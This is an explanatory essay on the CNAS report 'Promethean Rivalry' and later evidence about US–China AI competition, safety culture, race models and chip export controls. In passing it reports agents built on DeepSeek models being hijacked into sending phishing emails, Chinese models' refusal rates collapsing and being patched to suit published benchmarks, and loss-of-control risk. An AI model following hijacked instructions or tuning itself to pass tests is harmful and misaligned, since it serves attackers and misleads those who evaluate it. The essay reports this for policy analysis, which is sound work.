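# "Promethean Rivalry": the CNAS report on the stakes and safety risks of US–China AI competition

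## What does the report claim is at stake?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank in Washington, published Bill Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry: The World-Altering Stakes of Sino-American AI Competition* on 22 April 2025. Writing for American policymakers, Drexel argues that the contest between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI) will decide moral questions as well as military and economic ones: how armies may kill, how closely governments may watch their citizens, how far anyone may alter human genes, and how carefully countries handle technology that could cause a disaster. He expects little help from China on any of these, and concludes that the United States should build as large a technical lead as it can.

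CNAS (2025) credited the report to Drexel alone in its press release of the same day. He had left the organisation by then, and its notice for the launch event, *The Stakes of Sino-American AI Competition* (2025), lists him as a former fellow of its technology and national security programme. He is now a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank. According to its profile *Bill Drexel*, he has done investigative research in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the state monitors the Uyghur population, and held a scholarship at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

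The report came out at a nervous time in Washington. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) traces the current phase of the competition to late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared and the Biden administration first restricted semiconductor exports to China. Williams writes that confidence in American leadership collapsed in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a language model that rivalled the best American ones. That same month, on the second day of the new Trump administration, the White House hosted the announcement of Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI infrastructure. Drexel saw Stargate as a step towards state-backed efforts on the scale of the Manhattan Project. When CNAS introduced the launch panel on 29 April, it raised the fear, revived by DeepSeek's rise, that China might take the lead in the most transformative technology in a generation.

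### The Cold War analogy

In Greek myth, Prometheus steals fire from the gods and gives it to humanity. Drexel uses "Promethean" for technologies that change the basic conditions of human life. The two he counts from the last century are nuclear weapons, which gave humanity the means to destroy itself, and spaceflight, which let people leave the Earth. He takes the idea from the opening of *The Human Condition* by the political philosopher Hannah Arendt.

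In drawing its analogy with the Cold War, "Promethean Rivalry" argues that prestige and moral authority shaped that contest perhaps as much as the hard military and economic value of the technologies did. The American nuclear advantage was short-lived, the two arsenals settled into a decades-long stalemate, and nuclear energy gave neither economy the revolutionary boost that people had expected. Yet the prestige of having nuclear weapons drove other countries to seek them, and protest movements against the bomb became a political force that American governments had to reckon with at home and abroad. Space is the clearer example. The report says that neither Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, nor the American moon landing brought direct military or economic benefits, but that each advertised a political system to the world. (This understates Sputnik's military importance, since the rocket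 that carried it was also an intercontinental missile.) Space later became one of the few areas in which the superpowers cooperated, and the report treats that cooperation as a source of prestige too.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many critics reject the analogy because a nuclear weapon is a narrow military device, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. For that reason, scholars tend to avoid calling the AI competition as a whole an arms race. Hatz still finds the comparison useful for thinking about strategy and learning from past mistakes, since neither use requires the two technologies to be alike. Drexel accepts that they differ, writing that nuclear and space programmes had comparatively specific goals, whereas AI speeds up change in many fields that were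 already close to controversial transformations. Hatz also cites a 2022 study by Barnhart that uses the space race to make a point about Washington and Beijing similar to Drexel's point about prestige.

### The four domains

Drexel picks out four of these fields: conflict norms, state power, emerging bioethics and catastrophic risks. Different experts usually debate killer robots, surveillance states and designer babies separately, but he gives three reasons for considering them together.

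First, the same machine-learning techniques drive progress in all four domains, and an advance in one often helps the others, so societies will have to face the questions they raise at roughly the same time. A policy aimed at one domain will also affect the rest, as the Biden administration's controls on chip exports did. Second, governments are heavily involved in all four. The Chinese state is by far the largest customer for surveillance tools, both militaries are developing autonomous weapons, and both governments have put large sums into biotechnology. Third, each domain raises moral questions that concern everyone, so other countries will judge the two powers by how they answer them.

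The point about chip controls is hard to dispute. Drexel goes further and suggests that the mechanisms for restraining autonomous weapons may share much with those for limiting genome editing. That is less convincing, because armies and fertility clinics answer to different laws and inspectors, even if their software comes from the same research.

**Conflict norms** are the rules and expectations that govern how countries fight. AI changes targeting, logistics and battlefield decisions, and makes lethal autonomous weapons possible. These weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Drexel thinks AI could affect warfare more than nuclear weapons have, because armed forces have largely kept those for deterrence. He judges the American approach here to be the most coherent of the four, because Washington has said that people must exercise appropriate levels of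 judgement over the use of force. He worries that nobody may be legally responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, that soldiers will become detached from the violence they direct, and that the gap between advanced militaries and poorer ones will widen. He rates the two superpowers' influence as only medium, because less advanced countries can easily adapt AI tools for the battlefield themselves.

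On **state power**, meaning what governments can do to and for their citizens, Drexel puts China clearly ahead. Techno-authoritarianism, the use of digital tools for surveillance, censorship and political control, has a huge captive market in China and a growing one abroad through the Digital Silk Road, Beijing's programme for building digital infrastructure in other countries. A later essay, *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026), puts Beijing's spending on this ecosystem at tens of billions of dollars a year. Drexel complains that the United States has no clear vision of techno-democracy, which would use digital tools to strengthen open government. American companies make matters worse when they accommodate or even support authoritarian uses of their technology abroad. He fears that people in many countries will gradually lose individual freedom as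 their governments adopt Chinese systems and the habits of rule that go with them.

Yaqiu Wang, a researcher on human rights in China who was a panellist at the report's launch, has since helped to test part of this picture. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a June 2026 article for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), including Wang, point out that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising while digital control has deepened. The 2022 protests against COVID lockdowns spread across the country despite heavy censorship. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues acknowledge that surveillance may still be preventing other protests, so a rising count cannot show that it has failed. The count does suggest that AI has not given Beijing anything like total control.

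Their findings on exports are closer to Drexel's. A government that could never have built China's apparatus can now buy much of it, and they think the danger is greatest in countries already sliding towards autocracy. But the interested buyers include Indonesia, the Philippines and Sri Lanka as well as Myanmar's junta, and these governments seem to share a wish for more control over their populations, whatever their ideology. If so, an inspiring account of techno-democracy may not be what they want.

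**Emerging bioethics** covers the questions that arise as AI makes it easier to understand and change genomes. Drexel lists human genetic engineering, reproductive selection that could shade into eugenics, and military biotechnology. He describes this as the least developed of the four domains, where scientists have usually set the norms and diplomats have little experience. Neither country is clearly ahead of the other, but both lead everyone else, which gives them an unusual chance to shape the rules. He fears a race to the bottom, in which each side lowers its ethical standards because it expects the other to do so first.

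He bases his distrust of China here on what he calls its record of "grotesque genetic research and reproductive control", and cites an article that links the one-child policy to the gene-edited babies announced in 2018. The one-child policy was set by the state, but the babies are weaker evidence of official intentions, because a Chinese court imprisoned the scientist responsible, He Jiankui, in 2019.

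**Catastrophic risks** are the chances that AI causes or worsens a very large disaster, for instance through biology, cyberattacks or nuclear systems. Drexel includes loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend and cannot readily stop. He compares this to NotPetya, the 2017 cyberattack that spread far beyond its targets and eventually hit Russia, where it originated. He gives less weight to hypothetical systems that surpass human intelligence. He thinks the main danger is China's poor safety culture, meaning the habits and incentives that determine how carefully organisations handle dangerous technology and how openly they admit failure.

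CNAS published a table of Drexel's ratings. "Influence" is the sway that the United States and China have over how a domain develops.

| Domain | Examples of the issues | Sino-American influence | Potential for bilateral cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict norms | Autonomous weapons, moral judgement in automated warfare | Medium | Low |
| State power | Surveillance, censorship, predictive policing | High | Negligible |
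| Emerging bioethics | Genetic engineering, reproductive selection | High | Low |
| Catastrophic risks | AI in high-risk fields, loss of control | Medium | Medium-low |

Drexel sees negligible or low prospects for cooperation in the domains where the United States and China have the most influence. He rates the prospects highest for catastrophic risk, but only at medium-low, even though most of the two governments' AI diplomacy before he wrote had been on that subject.

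### From shared stakes to an American lead

The main argument runs in four steps:

1. The consequences in all four domains are so large, and so widely shared, that the United States and China ought to cooperate on them.
2. China will not cooperate to any great extent. Drexel speaks of its "diplomatic intransigence", and on state power he sees no incentive for either side to make a deal.
3. Without cooperation, two powers of nearly equal capability would probably fall into a race to the bottom over the norms for some of the most consequential technologies that people have ever made.
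4. The United States must therefore seek decisive technical superiority, a lead over China large enough to set norms without China's agreement, and must offer the rest of the world a vision of AI that it finds attractive.

Drexel anticipates the objection that a race for supremacy is itself the danger. He answers that the race is already under way and that there is no better feasible alternative. He then makes seven recommendations, ranging from more computing capacity to a presidential council on AI.

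The second step is a forecast, and the record of talks since April 2025 is direct evidence about it. The third has some theoretical support. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz reviews and which combines features of nuclear arms races and patent races, there are also particular dangers when competitors are closely matched. Nuclear history gives Drexel less support. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent and rejected it. They argue that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other, which would mean that near-equality helped to produce restraint.

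The fourth step also does not fully follow from the third. A large American lead could win customers and allies, and so spread American norms through diffusion, the adoption of a country's AI systems at home and abroad. It is harder to see how it would change what happens inside a Chinese laboratory or police station. Drexel's own account of the Cold War raises a further doubt, because the advantage he describes did not last. By June 2026 he had drawn that lesson himself, writing that neither side was likely to gain a lead big enough for hegemony, that Chinese laboratories tended to trail American ones by only months, and that Washington was fixated on "breakaway dominance". He remained interested in the other half of the fourth step, and still wanted a clear account of what democratic AI should be for.

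In the week the report was published, the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye called it groundbreaking in a Washington Examiner article, *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race*. He agreed that a clear American lead was essential and that cooperation with China on these subjects had been an illusion, but he was less enthusiastic about the report's proposals for new ethics bodies and an international statement on genetic engineering.

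### Economic cooperation and the question of neutrality

Drexel leaves out economic cooperation. He assumes it will be tremendously important to the rivalry, but says that others have covered it more fully and that it needs a different kind of analysis. The omission is fair, but it affects the result, because bargains are easiest to imagine in trade, where each country has things the other wants. Without trade, Drexel assesses China's willingness to cooperate mainly on subjects where the two governments' values or security interests conflict.

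He also states that he offers a descriptive assessment and does not mean "to advocate for a specific ethical stance". He keeps to this narrowly, in that he does not rule in his summary or introduction on which genetic changes are acceptable or when a machine may fire. But he calls Chinese research grotesque and China's advantage in state power "lamentable", warns of surrendering humanity's technological future to "a brutal authoritarian regime", and suggests that the United States arguably has a moral obligation to guide AI in accord with American values. Many readers will share these judgements, but they are ethical ones, and his argument depends on them. Identifying a race to the bottom requires a view of which standards are higher, and there would be no reason to care which country led without a preference for American norms over Chinese ones.

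## Is outcompeting China safer than making safety agreements with it?

In "Promethean Rivalry", Drexel fears that AI failures in biosecurity, cybersecurity or nuclear systems could cascade into a crisis for many countries. He also fears losing control of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and cites the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack as a precedent.

Russian military intelligence aimed NotPetya at Ukraine and hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It copied itself from computer to computer without further instructions and wiped machines at companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. NotPetya is a good example of how fast a failure could spread, but it is less helpful for understanding how AI agents fail, because it did only what its code specified, whereas an agent can find a method that nobody gave it. The United States was careless too, since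 NotPetya spread partly through EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had built and failed to keep secret.

Drexel sees three channels through which the United States and China can affect these risks: diplomatic agreements, industry forums and each country's own safety culture. He thinks China's safety culture is the greatest danger, whatever its regulations require. He therefore concludes that spreading American AI may do more good than "limited diplomatic agreements on AI safety", especially since talk of risk puts off many developing countries. He still recommends that Washington continue safety diplomacy discreetly.

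Outcompeting Chinese developers abroad can prevent one kind of disaster. A ministry in Jakarta that runs an American model instead of a Chinese one is not exposed to the Chinese model's flaws. But a developer in Beijing could still have an accident while building a model, however many foreign customers it had lost, and losing them might even make it hurry.

### Where the safety-culture argument comes from

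Drexel had been making this argument for two years. In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, a 2023 Foreign Affairs article, he and his CNAS colleague Hannah Kelley warned that Beijing's haste had led to disaster before. They argued mainly that the Chinese state suppresses news of mishandled disasters and routinely falsifies death tolls, so the public cannot demand change. They called the result "disaster amnesia". By contrast, when a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in Ohio in February 2023, legislators there began work on new safety rules. Drexel and Kelley's worst example from China is the radiation from at least 40 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996, to which they attribute nearly 200,000 early deaths.

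Drexel developed the point with Caleb Withers in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024). They defined a catastrophe as an event that demands the highest level of state response and that the state cannot manage at first. An existential disaster, by contrast, would overwhelm every state. They thought AI had not yet changed the risk of catastrophe much in any one field, but they wrote of an "outsized likelihood" that AI catastrophes would originate in China. They cited the Communist Party's push to speed up AI, its record of mismanaging crises, and its censorship of news about accidents.

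They also listed conditions of AI development that affect safety, including both "corporate and geopolitical competitive pressures" and "deficient safety cultures". By 2025 Drexel was relying heavily on the second. He still feared competitive pressure between near-equals, but he expected a large American lead to relieve it.

All this is an inference from how China has handled other technologies. That is a reasonable starting point, but outsiders can check AI more directly. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, whereas outsiders could never inspect a Chinese nuclear site so freely.

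### Safety practice in both countries

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign policy think tank in Washington, described a significant shift over two years in how China's AI community views and discusses safety. China now has a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it is a network of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They credibly claim official support, though the exact relationship is unclear. A network like this can bring ideas about safety to powerful people, but it is not a regulator and cannot stop the release of an AI model.

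China has binding rules that require developers to register public-facing AI products and pass a security assessment before deployment, which American federal law does not require. *Red Lines*, another CNAS report (Remler, 2026), describes these rules as a tool of political control. The rules require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values", and an official 2025 framework lists challenges to the existing social order among AI's safety risks.

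The test results Remler collects are the best support for Drexel's view. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. When hijacked, they sent phishing emails and downloaded malware. DeepSeek-R1 refused harmful requests about cyberattacks less than half as often as GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5. It scored 38.6 per cent on a test of practical virology, while human virologists averaged 22.6 per cent. Chinese regulations nominally require safeguards, but Remler found no technical paper on a Chinese model that mentioned testing for biological risks.

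From one generation of models to the next, Tencent's refusal rate on a set of harmful biology questions fell from 98 to 6 per cent, and ByteDance's fell from 96 to 7 per cent. Refusals recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the drop. Remler takes this as a sign that developers patch their models to suit published scores. But it also shows Chinese companies correcting a fault because outsiders had made it public, which is the feedback Drexel and Kelley thought was missing.

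These tests mostly measure how easily people can misuse or hijack a model. Remler leaves uncontrolled autonomous behaviour largely to other researchers because it may not be unique to Chinese systems. Many of his figures are also for DeepSeek-R1, which dates from January 2025. He argues that policymakers should judge Chinese models by what they can do, regardless of how far they trail the best American ones. A Chinese system that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American system is better, so a lead alone does not remove the danger.

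American companies publish much more about their safety work, but they do not always make their case well. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. The reviewers thought that Anthropic's survey of how people used its models gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. This is a serious criticism, but METR was able to make it in public. Taken together, the evidence favours Drexel on safeguards against misuse, but it does not show that American developers have solved loss of control.

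### Does racing lower standards at home?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that the idea of an arms race with China is lowering American standards. Their main concern is the risk threshold, the level of danger above which somebody has to act. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later developed the first formal risk analyses for nuclear power. Starr believed engineers should measure risks and democratic institutions should decide which ones to accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

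Safety engineers still set numerical limits on how often a system may fail. At the strictest standard level that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. They complain that AI companies promise in their frameworks that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or saying how small the chance must be. The companies then use the race with China to justify rapid military adoption. Adoption meant to protect the country will weaken it if the armed forces end up with unreliable models that an enemy can attack.

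Khlaaf and Myers West are concerned with weapons and critical infrastructure, and they dismiss existential risk as speculative, so their argument does not depend on fear of superintelligence. But the history they recount partly supports Drexel, because Americans worked out strict nuclear standards during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Rivalry therefore does not automatically lower standards.

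Competition with China gives people an argument for lowering safety standards. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the biggest American technology companies promote the race in newspaper advertisements and industry papers. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says officials might come to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seems worse.

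Drexel replies that the race has already begun and that nobody has a better feasible alternative. A race has certainly begun, but that does not settle how fast either country should go. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that there are better alternatives. They argue that a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, would increase the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and leave too little room for effective safety research. They doubt that the winner could dominate the losers, and think that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would deliver most of the benefits at much lower risk.

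They argue against something narrower than Drexel's proposal. He wants a lead in chips, data, talent and institutions, and a country could pursue all of these without rushing its most powerful models. Their alternative also needs Beijing's cooperation, which Drexel does not expect. But competition and safety talks can be combined. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026), who was President Biden's national security adviser, accepts intense competition but argues that neither side should race ahead without engaging the other on the dangers. Drexel's advice to continue safety diplomacy discreetly is closer to this position than his language about a race for supremacy suggests.

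CNAS has since published a different account of how risk relates to leadership. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) call risk management a prerequisite for progress. They fear that an AI disaster could hold back the American AI industry, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear energy for decades. They think private companies lack the commercial incentives to manage risks to the whole country. They want the federal government to be able to spot new dangers, change its rules quickly and contain incidents, and they recommend discussing incident response even with adversaries.

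Withers also co-wrote *Catalyzing Crisis*, and neither he nor his new co-authors want to slow American AI down. But their argument is hard to reconcile with Drexel's advice that Washington should focus less on risks when it promotes American AI abroad. If one accident could turn the public against the technology, then domestic safety helps keep a country ahead.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

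A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams and that each knows the other's capability. Call the leader's advantage *d* and its safety level *s*. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is then roughly what it can expect from winning. If it stays behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore afford this much safety and no more:

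*s* = the smaller of 1 and *d*/*e*

| Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |

In this model, Drexel is right that a close race is dangerous and that a bigger lead reduces the risk. But less hostility also reduces it, and halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. Armstrong and colleagues also give a formula for the chance of disaster when the size of the lead is not yet known. If each of two teams is equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1, the chance is about 59 per cent at an enmity of 0.8 and about 35 per cent at 0.4. They suggest that countries could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. The model does not show whether a larger lead or a friendlier rival would be easier to achieve. It also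 treats lead and enmity as independent, but an American campaign for supremacy could well make China more hostile.

Another difficulty is that *d* measures the gap between the top two teams, whatever their nationality. According to Remler, the leading Chinese systems rank behind those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If the two front-runners are both American companies, a wider American lead over China does not ease the competition between them. The model does, however, leave out Drexel's main worry. It assumes that every team has the same attitude to safety and that only the winner can cause a disaster, so a careless developer in third place poses no danger.

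Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. With two teams and an enmity of 0.8, the chance of disaster is 37.5 per cent if neither team knows either team's capability, and 59 per cent if both teams know both capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Secrecy may therefore reduce the danger of a race that nobody is trying to restrain, while still hindering an agreement to slow down.

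### "Years rather than months"

Drexel wrote in April 2025 that progress would be incremental and "unfold over years rather than months". He called superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) theoretical and doubted whether anyone would ever build it. Both judgements made it easier to favour a long competition over urgent agreements.

The best test of the first is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed internal performance data and interviewed about 15 employees to assess whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged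 from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

If the faster pace continues, progress that used to take two years will take one, or between a little over eight months and 22 months across METR's range. Drexel's phrase is still defensible at the slow end, but policymakers should not count on that pace, because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), also from METR, adds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

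None of this proves that superintelligence is near, since much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and success at these may not carry over to messier work. Mowshowitz (2026) goes further than METR in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. At the least, AI now contributes measurably to its own improvement, and governments have much less reason to leave superintelligence out of their planning than they had in early 2025.

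Competition also limited what METR could publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. This is far less restrictive than Chinese censorship, since METR was free to announce the redactions and state its conclusions about risk. But the public cannot check some of the most important evidence on how fast AI is advancing.

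Drexel described agents as "emerging" in April 2025. METR has since investigated how agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a real hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It has also published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk that developers of the most advanced AI will lose control of it.

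## What did the report ask Washington to do, and what has happened since?

The recommendations that CNAS published with "Promethean Rivalry" ask the United States to:

1. Expand its lead over China in computing capacity ("compute"), data, talent and institutions.
2. Create a President's Council on Artificial Intelligence to consider the most basic questions AI raises for open societies, and to plan how AI could strengthen American democracy.
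3. Stay realistic about how little talks with China can achieve on warfare, genetic engineering and catastrophic risks.
4. Promote a hopeful vision of American AI abroad, with less emphasis on risk.
5. Keep building norms for AI in armed forces and in the command of nuclear weapons and, more discreetly, for AI safety.
6. Lead a political declaration on responsible uses of AI in biotechnology.
7. Found a techno-democracy innovation fund with partner countries, worth 15 per cent of China's estimated annual spending on techno-authoritarian procurement.

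Of the report's recommendations, Washington has acted most on keeping the US technical lead and promoting a hopeful message about AI, both of which the Trump administration already wanted. Vice President JD Vance made the optimistic case for AI in Paris in February 2025, two months before the report came out. In July 2025 the administration published an AI Action Plan about winning the race, along with orders to speed up permits for data centres and promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay copied on QOSHE, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl calls the plan's premise misleading because it treats AI as a contest with a single finish line, while the United States and China are taking different paths.

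### Selling chips to the competitor

Chips are the part of the lead that the American government can control most directly, and its policy on them has gone back and forth. In April 2025, the month of Drexel's report, the administration halted exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within American export limits. It reversed the decision three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025).

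In January 2026 the Commerce Department made it possible to license sales of the more powerful H200 chip to China. It had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the department now decides case by case, under strict conditions. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of its recent work, includes a warning from Janet Egan and James Sanders that these sales threaten a key American advantage, because Chinese laboratories have had to train their models on weaker hardware.

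It is unclear how much of that advantage the United States has sold. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the official in charge of export controls told Congress that H200 exports had been minimal. But ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) describes a congressional report that counted approvals for 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD by 11 May, about a quarter of what the two companies had asked to sell to firms with Chinese ties. The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. Approved chips are not necessarily sold, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Still, the government was willing to let Chinese companies buy hundreds of thousands of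 chips that Drexel's first recommendation would have kept from them.

Chinese companies could also get chips outside China. From May 2025, the Trump administration declined to enforce the AI Diffusion rule, a worldwide framework for advanced chips that the Biden administration had finalised in its last days. That left it unclear whether a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a licence. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole letting Nvidia's top chips reach Chinese* cites an industry source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached such subsidiaries. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that these subsidiaries need licences wherever they are (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

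A company can also rent computing power over the internet without owning a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, addressed this in November with a rule on remote access through third countries. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce regulation. The rule requires data centres to have a licence for their advanced chips if they provide significant computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that no further restrictions were necessary.

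By December 2026, the controls were tighter than at the start of the year, but for a long period Chinese firms had been able to buy or rent a good deal of American computing power. Egan and Michelle Nie, also writing for CNAS, recommend controlling chipmaking equipment as well, because this would limit what China can produce for years.

American policy on talent has been no more consistent with the report. Laye, who had backed the technical lead in the Washington Examiner, called for a special visa for Chinese AI researchers who wanted to defect, and for recruiting Europe's best people within two years. In September 2025 Trump instead put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main visa American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

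### How large is the lead?

Estimates of America's lead over China in AI depend on the test. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the best American models. On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 cost 40 per cent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and finished ahead of it in the text ranking of Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios concluded that the American lead, which policymakers had put at six to 12 months, might have collapsed.

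A week later the American and British governments published much less flattering results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their testing bodies, CAISI and UK AISI, asked Kimi K3 to develop attacks exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. They also had it attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

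| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws: full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated network: average step reached | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Simulated network: complete attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 attempts for the best two |

These tests were preliminary and covered only cyber skills, so they do not measure how far behind Kimi K3 is in general. But they show that a model's popularity with users is a poor guide to how well it handles long, difficult tasks. Clark (2026) makes a similar point in *Import AI 465* about other results from the British institute, arguing that open-weight models can look strong and still generalise less well than the best closed models. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the test results support him.

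Kimi K3 nevertheless clearly outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks but reached only step 11 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

Chinese models stay so close partly because of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Adversarial Distillation*, by Remler and Ben Hayum and summarised in the CNAS digest, describes Chinese developers accessing American models without permission and copying their abilities, which lets them advance much faster than they otherwise could. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at the hardest attacks. That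 is plausible, since American companies' public models have safeguards against requests for help with attacks and would give a copier few good examples.

Distillation complicates Drexel's strategy, which calls for the United States to have the best AI and spread it around the world. Any customer can collect a model's answers and use them to train a competing model. An American company could protect its lead by keeping its best model to itself, but then nobody abroad would adopt it.

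Remler and Hayum see distillation partly as a way around export controls, which have left Chinese developers short of computing power. If those developers are still only months behind, having more chips is unlikely on its own to give the United States a decisive technical lead. The extra chips may be more valuable for running AI than for training it, because a country with more chips can run more copies of a model.

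Drexel notes in his June 2026 essay that the American nuclear monopoly lasted "just four short years". That is a discouraging precedent for a lead of eight months, which is a sixth as long. But the value of a lead in months depends on how fast the technology improves. If AI improves at twice the earlier pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic's models on well-defined tasks, eight months contain as much progress as 16 used to. The United States could therefore stay the same number of months ahead while the gap between its models' abilities and those of China's models widens.

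Many customers do not need the best model. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company was using Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. If an American company with easy access to the best models chooses a Chinese one, a technical lead alone will not be enough to win over a ministry with less money. DW (2026) describes "good enough" technology as a deliberate Chinese strategy in response to American chip controls.

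### Did talk of risk drive developing countries away?

Drexel argues for a more hopeful message because, he writes, many developing countries doubted the American emphasis on existential risk and feared that strict safety rules would keep them from using AI fully. He says that Beijing encouraged these doubts and fears, which he compares to the resentment between nuclear "haves" and "have-nots" in the Cold War.

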